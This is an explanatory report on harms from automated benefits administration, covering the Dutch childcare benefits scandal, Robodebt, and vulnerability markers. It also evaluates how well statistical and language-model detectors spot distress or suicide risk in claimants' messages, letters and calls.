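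During some periods, any debt above a certain amount led directly to the label. Because the all-or-nothing rule inflated debts, a parent who was €300 short could owe €10,000, and staff could then treat the size of that debt as evidence of bad faith. This may explain why the label was much more common in childcare benefit, where the sums were larger. Staff applied it in about 12% of the childcare applications that the model selected (3,085 of 26,054), compared with under 1% of the rent benefit applications.

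Between 2012 and 2019 the office labelled about 25,000 to 35,000 people in this way. The Venice Commission, citing the first inquiry, reports that the label was unjustified in 94% of cases. That figure covers cases where the office had no clear evidence, had not properly recorded its reasons, or had not told the parents what they were. It therefore does not mean that 94% of the parents were proved innocent, but it does show that the office almost never had a properly documented basis for denying someone a payment plan.

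### Silence, debt and family breakdown

The law required the office to ask for missing information, send a reminder if the parent did not answer, and only then stop the benefit. The office's sample included 100 childcare applications that the model had selected and that ended with the benefit stopped. Staff had requested information in 92 of these cases and received no reply or an incomplete one in 88, but they sent a reminder in only six. In some procedures the office stopped the payment on the same day it sent the reminder, which was unlawful.

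The researchers, who were benefits staff, judged that nearly all the request letters stated clearly what the parent should send. Parents who did not reply may have found the letters less clear, been unable to find the documents, or never opened the envelope. A phone call might have shown which, but staff called the parent or somebody else involved in only 15 of the 100 cases.

Parents who wanted an explanation had to ring a call centre, since local social services had no power over the benefit. According to the Venice Commission, staff apparently had internal instructions from 2013 not to help the parents under suspicion. In 2017, the national ombudsman criticised the excessive delays in handling formal objections in the CAF 11 case. Of the 600 sampled applications selected by the model, 67 led to an objection or a request for review, and 46 of these succeeded. The study does not explain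 why so few parents challenged decisions.

When the benefit stopped, the parent in the example would have to pay €1,000 a month for childcare instead of €167, on top of any repayments. If she took her child out of care to save money, she might also have to give up her job and lose the income she needed to repay the debt.

The Tweede Kamer concluded that the refusal of payment plans had left many parents in poverty for years. Dutch News reports that people lost their homes and marriages broke up, but gives no numbers for either. It also reports that social workers removed more than 1,600 children whose parents were affected by the scandal.

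The figure for children counts removals in affected families, and some of those children might have gone into care anyway. The model tended to select single parents and people on low incomes, who may already have had more contact with child protection services. To estimate how many removals the scandal caused, researchers would have to compare these families with similar ones that never received a repayment demand. Debt, eviction and constant stress plausibly contributed to some of the removals, but the total does not show which ones. The Commissie Toeslagen en Uithuisplaatsingen, a committee chaired by Mariëtte Hamer, examined what had led to the removals and urged the authorities to work out remedies with the children and parents.

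### What the two inquiries found

The 2020 inquiry asked what ministers had known and why the practice had lasted so long. It concluded that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed government and parliament for making a law too strict to do justice to individual cases, the tax authority for running the benefit as a mass process, and the administrative courts for years of upholding harsh treatment that the law did not require. Ministers testified that they had not known about the group stops or how readily officials alleged intent. The committee also found that parliament had repeatedly received late, incomplete or incorrect information. The inquiry's remit left out blacklists and risk profiles, so its report does not establish how much harm the model did.

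The second inquiry, the House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and justice", 2024), covered fraud policy across social security and did examine risk profiling. It traces the harm to the design of the system. The state made people responsible for supplying accurate information under rules that made mistakes likely, then punished mistakes as fraud. Spending cuts worsened the service, while the promise of recovered money encouraged agencies to look for fraud "even where none existed". The committee also blamed MPs and journalists for driving the crackdown. It found that risk-based checks had violated people's rights to privacy and equal treatment. This is compatible with the benefits office's later study, because a check can discriminate in whom it targets and still be equally harsh on everyone.

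The committee warned that the same thing could happen again. Its recommendations included giving citizens a right to personal contact with the government and abolishing the benefits system. By then the state had begun a recovery operation for the parents.

### The comparison with Robodebt

Many Robodebt debts existed only because of income averaging, and an accurate calculation would have removed them. In the Dutch case, parents often did have a gap in their payments or paperwork, and the injustice was the size of the debt the office imposed for it. Checking the arithmetic would not have helped the parent who was €300 short, because her €10,000 debt followed correctly from the rule. Anyone testing a benefits system therefore has to check both whether the error is real and whether the consequence is proportionate to it.

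Both agencies had a savings target, and both left people without a workable way to reach someone who could correct mistakes. Under Robodebt, officers had to send callers back to the website. At the Dutch benefits office, officials looked at every file the model selected, so human involvement alone did not protect people there either. Guidelines largely let those officials decide whether to flag a parent for further checks, but the all-or-nothing rule gave them no discretion to reduce the repayment.

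## Deciding before launch who needs a person from the start

An automated channel will harm some people even if it works well for everyone else. A man in hospital may not see a letter until its deadline has passed. A woman whose violent former partner can open her online account cannot safely discuss her benefits there. An agency can foresee many of these cases before launch, and holding back a letter is far easier than undoing its effects.

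The agency needs to list people the channel could badly hurt as well as people who cannot use it. Someone with severe depression may have no trouble logging on, yet a sudden demand for thousands of dollars could put him in danger. For automated debt letters, the list might begin like this:

| Group | What could go wrong | How the agency could find them |
|---|---|---|
| Former claimants who have moved | The letter goes to an old address and the software treats silence as agreement | Returned mail, or no recent use of the online account |
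| People in hospital or prison | They miss the deadline | Records from those institutions, where the law allows sharing |
| People without internet access | They cannot upload evidence | A history of contact only by phone or in person |
| People who have told staff about suicidal thoughts | The demand adds to the danger | Staff notes and markers |
| People escaping family violence | The abuser sees a message or a new address | Disclosure to staff or to a support service |

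The last column is the hardest to fill in. If the agency cannot say how it will find a group, it has not protected that group, even if its policy promises to.

### Writing the exclusion into the software

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommended that Services Australia clearly document who is exempt from any compliance process, such as a check for overpayments (Recommendation 11.1). It also recommended that the technical specification include the mechanism for exempting them, unless a technical reason prevents this.

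Programmers build from the specification, so if the policy promises extra care and the specification has no matching step, the software will send vulnerable people the same letter as everyone else. A usable step might require the software to check the file for any of seven listed codes before creating a letter. If it finds one, or the lookup fails, it holds the letter and passes the case to a named team, which must phone within two working days. Testers can then run invented files through the system to confirm that it holds the letter in both cases.

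Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, which penalises jobseekers who do not meet their obligations, is a later example of what happens when this work is not done. The law required officials to consider each person's circumstances before cutting off payments, but they did not. Shepparton News reports that the framework unlawfully cancelled the payments of 964 jobseekers between April 2022 and July 2024. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* examines why the responsible department had not built a protection into its "policies, processes and systems", and why it took so long to notice.

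### How vulnerability markers work

A vulnerability marker is a flag on a person's file, which can be just a code with start and end dates, that marks the case for different treatment by staff or software. In Australia, staff generally add such notes based on what people tell them, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) to the Commission. Under Services Australia's guidance, staff who identify a vulnerability should update the record where required, offer suitable payments and connect the person with other help, though not every case needs a specialist. A 2024 copy of Services Australia's *Identifying customer vulnerability and risk issues* covers only Centrelink and refers staff to separate instructions for child support and for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Anyone designing a marker should therefore check whether it will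 reach staff and software elsewhere in the agency.

A marker has no effect unless somebody has programmed the software to respond to it. In the first online version of Robodebt, some people with markers received a different opening letter and were offered a review with help from staff. The minister, Alan Tudge, described a much stronger protection in a radio interview in February 2017, when he said that people with a marker "will not be sent any sort of notice".

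Two days later a member of the public, Lyndsey Jackson, asked the Department of Human Services what counted as vulnerability, how many people had markers, who could add one and when they expired. In *Your Freedom of Information Request* (2017), the department ruled the request invalid because it asked questions instead of seeking documents. The reply did link to some public guidance, filed under "job-seekers".

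Judging by that filing, the markers seem to have existed mainly to help staff apply "mutual obligations", the tasks people must do in return for some payments, such as looking for work. Students and former claimants have no such tasks, so staff had less reason to record an illness on their files, but Robodebt could still send them a debt.

The Attorney-General's Department, summarising the Commission's report, describes two more markers, for released prisoners and for people with significant caring responsibilities, which officials decided were not relevant to debt reviews. This is hard to defend, because someone just out of prison may have no payslips or settled address, and a full-time carer may not have time to ring old employers. Later staff guidance, published on the freedom of information site Right to Know, lists leaving prison as a possible reason for a vulnerability code, but the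 code will not help if officials ignore it in the next program.

During at least some periods, the department also offered the assisted review only to people with a current marker, though older markers were still visible on the file. Community Legal Centres Australia reports that staff applied markers inconsistently and that they often "lapsed". Suppose an officer adds a six-month marker in March for a woman with severe anxiety. In November the software finds no current marker and sends her the standard letter, although nobody has checked whether she is better. Robodebt also concerned earnings from years earlier, so even if she had recovered, she might have lost the paperwork from the months when she was ill.

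### Rhys Cauzzo

Rhys Cauzzo, who had severe depression and anxiety, was 28 when he died by suicide on 26 January 2017. Debt collectors had been pursuing him for A$28,000 in supposed overpayments from about five years earlier. The New Daily reports that the sum was based on faulty calculations.

The department had known for more than a year that he was ill. In September 2015 it learned that he had anxiety and depression and had reported thoughts of suicide. That should have led to a marker on his file, but nobody added one.

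After the press reported Cauzzo's death, Tudge asked the department to investigate. According to AAP, the Commission found that Tudge had wanted to be able to tell Cauzzo's mother he was confident the department "had done everything correctly". The investigators looked at whether staff had followed procedures, and the Commission judged their examination superficial. Their report recorded the September 2015 warning, but they failed to identify that it should have led to a marker. Tudge wrote to Cauzzo's mother that the department had handled the case "appropriately, professionally and sensitively". The Commission also found that Kathryn Campbell, who ran the department, and her deputy Malisa Golightly were preoccupied with distancing the death from the online scheme.

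A marker might not have saved him. It could have lapsed before the collectors called, and at best it led to a review with a member of staff, who might have applied the same averaging rule. But it would have given the department a reason to have someone check his file before demanding money. Other agencies could easily repeat the mistake made in the later review of how his case was handled. Investigators who ask only whether staff followed the steps for vulnerable people will find nothing wrong when staff never recognised the person as vulnerable. They need to establish first what the agency knew and when, then ask what it should have done.

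### The Commission's four recommendations

The Commission's recommendations on vulnerability are a good checklist for any agency. The statuses below come from the Australian Government's *Robodebt Royal Commission Implementation update* (2024).

| Recommendation | Question to settle before launch | Status, November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 11.1: document who is exempt | Does the specification contain the exemption, as well as the policy? | Ongoing |
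| 11.2: record anything that affects a person's ability to deal with a compliance check | Can staff mark any file, including those of people with no job-search duties? | Implemented |
| 11.3: speak to the person before removing a marker | Can any marker still expire automatically? | Ongoing |
| 11.4: plan for vulnerable groups in each program and consult their advocates | Has the agency written down who will struggle and what it will do for them? | Ongoing |

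The government accepted all four in November 2023. A year later, in the Department of Social Services' *Reforms repairing Robodebt wreckage*, the minister said that Services Australia had implemented 25 of its 26 recommendations, including these four. The official table may have counted as ongoing the 11 of the 26 that were still with an independent body for final checks, which could explain why the two accounts differ. In July 2025 the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare organisations, complained in *Key Robodebt RC recommendations still not implemented two years on* that the government had not implemented all of the Commission's recommendations.

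In Recommendation 11.3, the Commission asked Services Australia to remove any feature that let markers expire automatically. The government accepted this, but its response described existing staff guidance and did not promise to remove the feature. Services Australia's *Vulnerability Strategic Commitment* (2026), which replaced an older strategy in February, lists better staff training and a wider channel for legal advocates among the changes made so far, but does not mention markers. None of these documents confirms that automatic expiry has ended.

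One reasonable objection to permanent markers is that the number of marked files grows each year, and staff may stop taking the markers seriously. Another is that a man who had a breakdown in 2015 may resent finding it on his file in 2026. The Commission's answer was to remove a marker once the person, or evidence about them, confirms that the problem is over. Software could support this by creating a task for staff on the review date and keeping the marker in place until someone completes it.

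Consulting advocates, as 11.4 requires, does not bind an agency to follow their advice. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paused parts of the Targeted Compliance Framework and set up a reference group that included welfare and disability organisations. Officials had cancelled more than 80,000 payments under these rules in the year before the pause. The department's secretary promised to resume the paused powers only when satisfied that its processes and IT systems would work lawfully. On 19 October 2026 the department announced that it would restart some payment cancellations. That day, the Antipoverty Centre (2026), in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, published a joint protest by five members of the group, who said their questions remained unanswered and doubted that staff could handle the extra calls. The department restarted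 two of the powers on 26 October.

### Finding the people on the list

Self-disclosure is the cheapest way to find people who need help, and often the most accurate, since they know their own circumstances. The Australian government notes that disclosure is voluntary in most cases, so an agency cannot expect to identify everyone who needs help. People who are ashamed or too ill to explain their situation are among the least likely to disclose it.

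Staff notes record some of what people mention in passing. In Cauzzo's case, though, the department had the information in 2015 but did not put it in a form that a later program could use. Software that checks only codes misses anything written in a free-text note. Scanning old notes and letters for warning signs could recover some of this information, but it also introduces errors.

Outside organisations can also help identify who needs a person from the start, since someone who distrusts the benefits agency may confide in a charity or a lawyer. Services Australia now has staff working alongside selected non-government organisations and gives community legal advocates a direct line to the agency. Its published progress list does not include how many people it has found in these ways or how much harm it has prevented.

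Data from other bodies can identify people who have told nobody that they are struggling. The Catalan energy scheme finds them through suppliers' lists of customers in arrears. It works partly because the search has a narrow purpose and a match leads straight to help with keeping the power on.

South Korea searches much more broadly. After a mother and two daughters in severe hardship died in Seoul in 2014, the government began combining records of problems such as unpaid health insurance premiums and utility shutoffs. Since the end of 2015, a statistical model has used these records to identify households that may be in crisis, and local officials then contact them. The lists are long, and in 2024 the government began using an automated voice system to make the first call, ask about the household's difficulties and pass the answers to officials.

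Identifying people in need through data helps only if officials can then find them. In 2022, another Korean mother and two daughters, who had fallen far behind on their health insurance, died in Suwon. The system had detected the arrears, but officials went to the family's registered address when they were living elsewhere.

Automated first calls let officials reach more households, and some people may find it easier to admit to a machine that they have no food. But these calls can also miss people who need help, because people who owe money often avoid unknown numbers, and a person in despair may say that everything is fine. If the system closes a case after three unanswered calls, it repeats Robodebt's mistake of treating silence as an answer. An unanswered call should move the household up the list for a visit.

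Agencies often report how many households a search flagged, but a better measure of whether the search helped is how many households received a payment or service they would otherwise have missed. To estimate this, an agency could delay contact for a randomly chosen group of lower-risk households and compare them with lower-risk households contacted right away. Delaying help for the households that look most at risk would be hard to justify.

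### Fear, sudden crises and sensitive data

Claimants have some reason to fear that disclosure will count against them. Australia has used "income management", which restricts how people spend part of their benefit, and officials could impose it on some people because they judged them vulnerable. *Vulnerability* (2018), an article on social security law, notes that A$273.2 million of payments were under income management in 2016–17, though that total covers people placed on it for any reason. In the Netherlands, a flag on a parent's file could mean more manual checks in future, and a flag meant to help someone can look much the same in a database as one marking suspicion.

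An agency can reduce this fear by recording the help a person needs instead of the diagnosis. With a note such as "Phone before sending any debt letter", staff know what to do without learning whether the reason is psychosis or domestic violence. Services Australia's booking system already lets people say they will bring a support person. The agency should also tell people exactly who will see a marker and bar fraud investigators from using it to select cases. That ban is credible only if access controls enforce it and an outside auditor can check the logs.

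Recording less also limits the damage if data leaks. European and British data protection law gives health information special protection, and an agency needs a specific legal basis to hold it. Australian officials say that information about a person's circumstances is also available to "service delivery partners", which may help those partners treat people well but lets more staff read it. Searches like South Korea's are more intrusive because they gather records on millions of households that have not asked for help. An agency proposing such a search should have to show that less intrusive methods would miss people the search could reach, and should keep the results away from debt recovery.

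Better data will not identify people whose crises are sudden. A healthy, employed woman who breaks down over a false demand had no vulnerability marker on her record that morning. People can also be bereaved or made redundant before their records are updated. The agency needs protections that do not depend on identifying these people first. Australians repaying a benefit debt, for example, can now pause their repayments themselves during a disaster or crisis, without waiting for an officer to classify them as vulnerable.

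### A human route for everyone

Some of these difficulties disappear if anyone can reach a member of staff without giving a reason, because nobody has to disclose an illness to qualify and no marker has to be kept up to date. The Commission recommended that people be able to deal with Services Australia online, by phone or in person, and called for more face-to-face help. It also accepted, as an "unfortunate reality", that the agency must be selective about extra assistance.

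The staff time needed depends on what the human route offers. At its height Robodebt sent 20,000 letters a week. If every recipient had taken a 15-minute phone appointment, which Services Australia now lets people book online, the calls would have used 5,000 staff hours a week, or 200 people spending 25 hours each on the phone. Services Australia took on 3,000 extra frontline staff at the start of 2024, so finding 200 is not impossible. An agency without enough staff for one conversation per debt letter is probably sending too many letters. Checking a disputed debt properly, however, would take much longer than 15 minutes.

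Offering everyone a way to reach a person still leaves out those who never call. The department already knew about Cauzzo's illness, and he should not have had to ask for special treatment. An agency therefore needs both a human route open to everyone and markers for the smaller group whom staff should contact first. Where the agency can tell neither that a person is safe nor that they have received its letter, the software should not start recovering money until a member of staff has reached them. Some people will exploit this by ignoring the phone, and the agency will collect some genuine debts later than it would like, but the delay usually matters little when the debts are already years old.

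## Detecting distress in letters, messages and calls

A vulnerability marker cannot protect someone whose crisis has just begun, but that person may write to the agency about it, and software can scan the message long before a busy official reads it. The DWP runs two such tools, one for the messages that Universal Credit claimants type into their online accounts and one for paper post. It published a record of each tool in late 2025.

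### Messages in the Universal Credit journal

Claimants and staff write to each other in an online "journal". According to DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages*, the department's detector scans about 2 million of these messages a month and flags any that may indicate a risk of harm. It uses only the message text, so it cannot account for a marker on the person's file or a recently stopped payment. DWP says this limits the sensitive data the tool handles, but accepts that the lack of context may cause errors.

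The method is logistic regression, a statistical technique much simpler than a language model. The software searches each message for words and phrases that have weights learned from past messages. It adds up the weights and converts the total into a probability. In an invented example, every message starts at −5, "suicidal" adds 4 and "tonight" adds 1.5. A message with both words scores 0.5, which the formula 1/(1 + e^−0.5) converts to a probability of 62%. A message with only "tonight" scores −3.5, which converts to 3%. If the threshold is 50%, the software flags only the message with both words. The DWP has not published its actual weights or threshold.

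A flagged message appears in red on the case manager's screen, which the manager checks "periodically". The manager reads it, decides what to do and can remove the flag. Staff still read the other messages, and the DWP's staff guidance, *Journal messaging*, tells them to flag any worrying message the software misses. Before the detector was introduced, specialist staff added all flags by hand, which took more than 24 hours. The DWP gives no figure for how quickly staff now respond. Nobody replies outside office hours, although claimants can write at any time.

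The DWP built the model from 53,635 urgent messages and a random sample of 5,354,268 others, using 80% for training and 20% for testing. The labels came from the specialist staff, who had flagged only messages containing particular keywords. An urgent message without a keyword could therefore be labelled non-urgent, and the model would learn to classify similar messages the same way. The DWP acknowledges this problem.

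The DWP also removed emojis, punctuation, very rare words and "stop words", common words that programmers often discard as uninformative. Some standard stop-word lists would reduce "I don't want to be here any more" to "want". The DWP does not say which list it used. Removing rare words could also discard unusual misspellings, and the DWP lists non-standard spelling as a risk.

### Recall, precision and the threshold

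Recall is the share of urgent messages that a detector flags, and precision is the share of flagged messages that are urgent. If 10,000 of a month's 2,000,000 messages are urgent, a detector with 80% recall catches 8,000 and misses 2,000. If it also wrongly flags 2% of the other 1,990,000, it raises 39,800 false alarms. Staff have 47,800 flags to review, and precision is about 17%. At five minutes a flag, the review takes about 4,000 hours, a month's work for roughly 27 full-time staff.

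This detector correctly leaves 98% of harmless messages alone. Its precision is low because harmless messages outnumber urgent ones by 199 to 1.

The agency can lower the threshold to catch more urgent messages, but this also causes more false alarms. The table shows what might happen in the same month at each setting, using invented error rates.

| Threshold | Urgent messages caught | Urgent messages missed | False alarms | Precision | Review time |
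|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6,000 | 4,000 | 9,950 | 38% | 1,300 hours |
| Medium | 8,000 | 2,000 | 39,800 | 17% | 4,000 hours |
| Low | 9,000 | 1,000 | 99,500 | 8% | 9,000 hours |

Lowering the threshold from medium to low catches another 1,000 urgent messages and takes about 5,000 extra hours of work, or five hours for each additional urgent message. That may be a good use of staff time if the messages are about suicide. If an agency cannot spare the hours, flags will build up and urgent messages will wait alongside false alarms. Choosing the threshold is therefore partly a staffing decision, and a senior official should make it openly instead of leaving it to the data scientists.

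The DWP's published figures for 2024 are close to the medium row, with recall of 79.7% and precision of 15.3%. The department says low precision is expected for such a rare outcome, and the arithmetic supports this. But it does not publish the number of urgent messages, so outsiders cannot tell how many the detector missed. If there were 10,000 urgent messages a month, the detector would miss about 2,030 and produce about 52,000 flags, compared with about 200 missed and 5,200 flags if there were 1,000.

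The recall figure may also be too high. Suppose the detector caught 7,970 of the 10,000 messages that staff labelled urgent, but only 500 of another 5,000 urgent messages that contained no keywords. Its real recall would be 8,470 out of 15,000, or 56%. The DWP does not explain how it decided which messages from 2024 were truly urgent. If it relied on the flags that staff added and removed, the figure leaves out urgent messages that both the software and staff missed.

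The department monitors "accuracy and precision" on a dashboard and can retrain the model if either becomes unacceptable. Neither measure would reveal a fall in recall. In the illustrative month, a detector that never flagged anything would be 99.5% accurate.

### The letter scanner

The department's other detector processes about 25,000 scanned documents a day. DWP's *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner* describes these as "whitemail", roughly all physical post except the department's own forms. The researcher Anna Dent reports in *DWP AI* that the DWP told her it introduced the tool in 2023.

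Software first converts the print or handwriting into text and removes personal details. The scanner then looks for eight kinds of vulnerability, including suicide and self-harm, domestic abuse, and drug and alcohol misuse. If it finds one, it adds the letter's reference number and the kind of vulnerability to a daily list. Otherwise a companion tool sorts the letter by subject, such as a change of address. An analytics team checks the list and passes cases to the relevant benefit team or to specialists, who can open the original letter and decide whether to act. The DWP says the scanner does not influence decisions about entitlement.

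The scanner uses BART, a language model from Facebook's AI laboratory with about 406 million parameters, which is small by current standards. The version the DWP chose estimates whether one statement follows from another. The software can turn a theme into a statement such as "This letter is about suicide", and the model scores how strongly the letter supports it. This technique, called zero-shot classification, needs no labelled letters for training. Unlike a word list, it could in principle recognise "I can't see a way to carry on" as a sign of danger even if nobody had listed the phrase. The DWP retrains the model only for fine-tuning or changes such as a new type of form.

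The department says its developers measured precision and recall but publishes neither figure. They tested the model on at least 15 synthetic documents per theme, some publicly available examples and two redacted real letters, and reported no failures. A perfect score on 15 letters is weak evidence, because a detector that misses 18% of such letters would still get all 15 right about one time in 20.

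Synthetic letters may also misrepresent how serious real ones are. In *VEILED-SH*, Tan, Chua and colleagues (2026) used language models to rewrite real posts about distress as chat messages, searches and answers to screening forms. Two of the researchers checked a sample and found that about 10% of the rewrites did not preserve the severity of the original.

After launch, staff reviewed the scanner's output every day and adjusted its thresholds, which the DWP says improved precision. Reviewing the flagged letters can reveal false alarms, but to find the letters the scanner missed, someone has to read those it did not flag.

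The DWP also says it removes "protected characteristics" from letters before the model processes them. In British law these include disability, which can cover a long-term mental illness, yet the scanner also checks for mental health. The record contains no explanation of how the software removes information about disability while keeping information about mental health. It also omits the number of letters flagged, the share of flags that were correct, any results by group and how long it takes for somebody to contact the writer.

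### How well language models recognise a crisis

The DWP considered large language models for journal messages but does not currently use them. Recent models recognise open statements of crisis well. *CRADLE Bench* (Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 600 Reddit posts that mental health professionals had labelled for suicidal thoughts, self-harm, abuse and other dangers, or as showing no crisis. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each found 87% to 88% of the correct labels, and their majority vote found 90%. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, found 65%.

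In the same test, Gemini returned no usable answer for 14 of the posts because its provider's content filter had blocked them. An agency that uses an outside company's model should send any blocked message straight to a member of staff, since the filter may block the messages the agency most needs to see. The professionals labelled only what had happened to the writer. A benefits agency would need rules that also cover other people, because a mother may write that her son is suicidal.

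A more recent model did even better on a narrower task. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to check conversations with a wellbeing chatbot. On a separate test set, the detector flagged all 58 conversations in which experts had found active suicidal thoughts and wrongly flagged 2 of the 309 that showed no sign of crisis. The comparison left out borderline conversations, where most mistakes are likely to occur, and some of the researchers work for a digital therapeutics company.

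Even this result does not show how the detector would perform on a channel with few urgent messages. If it caught every urgent message in the illustrative month and wrongly flagged 2 in every 309 harmless ones, it would raise about 12,900 false alarms and have a precision of 44%. But with only 309 conversations, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 2.3%, which would reduce precision to 18%, close to what the DWP gets from logistic regression.

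*Evaluating Generative Pretrained Transformer (GPT) models for suicide risk assessment* reports a sensitivity (recall) of 94% on synthetic patient journals. The specificity was 91%, meaning that the models wrongly flagged 9% of harmless entries. Even at these high rates, the models would produce 179,100 false alarms in the illustrative month, with a precision of 5%.

*Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents* (Bloom, Treves and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on text in which suicidal language was as rare as it might be in a benefits channel. Trained staff labelled 171,468 entries that 22 American teenagers had typed on their phones, and only 749, or 0.44%, concerned suicide. A word list written for young people and the language model GPT-4o mini each detected 86% of the suicide-related entries. Of the entries the word list flagged,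 57% concerned suicide, compared with 36% of those the model flagged. GPT-4o mini is now an old, small model, so the result may not hold for current models. Still, a well-designed word list can compete with a language model, and an agency should test one before paying for something larger.

Many correctly flagged entries did not come from a person in immediate danger. Staff coded the flagged entries from a larger group of teenagers and estimated that 20% of those about suicide were jokes or exaggeration. Only about 15% expressed the writer's own current, active and apparently sincere suicidal thoughts. Adults writing to a benefits agency probably joke less than teenagers texting friends, but the agency cannot assume that every mention of suicide means the same thing.

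Judging a person's underlying risk is harder than recognising what they have said. *Large Language Models and Text Embeddings for Detecting Depression and Suicide* (Lho, Park and colleagues, 2025) analysed sentences that 1,064 psychiatric patients had completed in a standard test. The models' area under the curve for high suicide risk was above 0.7. At 0.7, a model ranks a randomly chosen high-risk patient above a randomly chosen lower-risk one 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. *Is it possible to detect suicide risk on social media?*, a research review, warns against treating a detector of suicidal language as a predictor of suicide attempts. Staff should treat a flag as a reason to contact someone, but should not take the absence of a flag as evidence that a person is safe.

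### Indirect wording, dialect and translation

People in distress often do not say outright that they are in danger. *InvisibleBench* (2025) tested four models on 17 scenarios for AI that supports caregivers. On average, the models detected 37% of explicit crisis signals but only 14% of indirect ones, such as a remark that the person doesn't know how much longer they can go on. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, detected 58% and 31%. These scores come from a few scenarios and a provisional automated judge. They may be so much lower than those of Byun and colleagues partly because a model classifying posts is instructed to look for a crisis, while a chatbot also has to keep the conversation going. An agency should therefore run a separate detector over a chatbot's conversations instead of relying on the chatbot to detect distress.

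Experts also find indirect messages hard to judge. Tan and colleagues gathered 10,003 test messages, mostly from Singaporean sources, that include local idioms and youth slang such as "sewer slide" for suicide. Six practitioners labelled the same 30 messages for what the writer meant, why they wrote it and how to respond. On average, two practitioners from the same profession agreed on only about half of the labels that either had used. By contrast, two clinicians agreed almost perfectly about which of 1,800 simulated messages in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) showed a crisis. They only had to answer yes or no, which is easier, and clear test messages make both experts and software look more reliable than they will be with real correspondence.

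More than half of those 1,800 messages contained deliberate language errors, almost half used text-message shorthand, and about one in seven had an emoji or similar symbol. That makes them useful test material for any agency whose software, like the DWP's, discards emojis and rare spellings.

Dialect can also cause errors in software, particularly when it is used to detect emotion. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) compared how well models detect emotions in texts with few and many features of African American English. One model, SpanEmo, wrongly detected an emotion 25% of the time in texts with few of these features and 60% of the time in texts with many. The most accurate models also wrongly detected anger and disgust more often in texts with many of these features, and wrongly detected joy less often. In a benefits channel, such errors could lead staff to treat a frightened person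 as abusive.

The review *Computational methods for the identification of suicidal ideation* reports that most research data come from English-language posts on Reddit and X. Raihan, Puspo and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Mental Health*, instead tested seven models on posts about depression and suicidal thoughts in Arabic, Bengali, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish and Thai. They then repeated the test after using software to translate the posts into English and back. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

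| Suicidal posts, best prompting method | Original text | After machine translation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Spanish | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o, Arabic | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Ministral 8B, Spanish | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Ministral 8B, Arabic | 0.47 | 0.29 |

The larger model loses some accuracy, while the small one, already poor, becomes almost useless. These models are now old, but the comparison is a reason not to rely on translating every message into English and running a single English detector on the translations. The agency should also run the detector on the original wording and keep that wording for staff.

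Models can also rate the urgency of the same message differently depending on its language. In an example from *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios* (2026), human readers rated a sentence as highly urgent in every language, but the models' ratings ranged from "not urgent" to "critical". The study covers crisis messages in general, and one example cannot show how common this is.

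Claimants who write in English as a second language may express distress by translating an idiom word for word from their first language. Neither an English word list nor a detector built for their first language is sure to recognise it. An agency can check for this only by testing its detection tools on real messages from these claimants.

### Voice and emotion analysis

Software can check a phone call for signs of distress by turning the speech into text and looking for worrying words, or by analysing the sound of the voice, such as its pitch, pace and loudness. Peter Schofield, then the DWP's top official, told MPs that converting calls into text can help in "identifying serious harm risks", PublicTechnology reported. He did not mention judging callers' emotions from the sound of their voices. The department also uses voice software to direct calls.

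An agency can transcribe calls and run the same detector on them as on messages, but transcription errors could hide an important word. Background noise, a strong accent or crying makes these errors more likely.

Analysing the sound of a call might help detect distress when the caller's words are calm. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026) mentions two studies that used audio to separate high-risk from low-risk callers, one on an Australian telehealth service and one on a Chinese hotline. The review *Speech Emotion Recognition in Mental Health* describes research by Gerczuk and colleagues, who trained separate models for men and women because the vocal signs of risk differed between the sexes. This approach achieved 81% balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on high-risk and on low-risk people.

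That figure is too low for a busy phone line. Suppose 50 of 10,000 callers are in urgent danger and the software classifies 81% of callers correctly, both among those in danger and among the rest. It would catch about 40 of the 50 and wrongly flag about 1,900 others, so only about 2% of flagged callers would be in urgent danger. The review also notes that the way studies chose their participants may have biased the results, and most of the data are in English or Mandarin. A stroke, a speech impairment or a poor line can change how someone sounds without making them more distressed.

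The European Union's AI Act treats voice analysis and text analysis differently. It defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data, meaning data produced by technical processing of their physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Software that infers despair from a trembling voice can meet this definition, but software that infers it from a letter or a transcript does not, because words are not biometric data. Detectors like the DWP's would therefore fall outside the Act's rules on emotion recognition, even when they drew the same conclusion about the same person as voice software.

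The Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban does not cover an agency's use of it on callers, but the agency must tell them, and the Act classes the system as high-risk, with duties that apply from December 2027. Because the official on the call is at work, software that analyses both voices could break the workplace ban. A designer would need to exclude the official's voice before any analysis.

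Text detectors still have to comply with data protection law, and the EU's AI Act would classify one as high-risk if it helped decide who gets a benefit. Britain is outside the EU, so the Act does not govern how the DWP treats British claimants. On present evidence, an agency in Britain or the EU would do better to improve its transcripts and train its call handlers than to buy voice-emotion software.

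### How to test a detector

To estimate recall, an agency must have people read messages that the detector did not flag. In the illustrative month there are about 1,952,000 of these, including the 2,000 urgent ones the detector missed. A random sample of 10,000 would contain about ten missed urgent messages. With so few, chance alone could put the recall estimate anywhere from about 69% to 90%. Reading the sample at a minute a message would take 167 hours, far less than the 4,000 hours a month spent reviewing flags.

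The agency can get a better estimate without reviewing more messages by taking more of the sample from those that scored just below the threshold, where misses are likely to be more common. Analysts then have to weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. The sample should still include some messages with very low scores, since an urgent message with none of the expected words may be among them.

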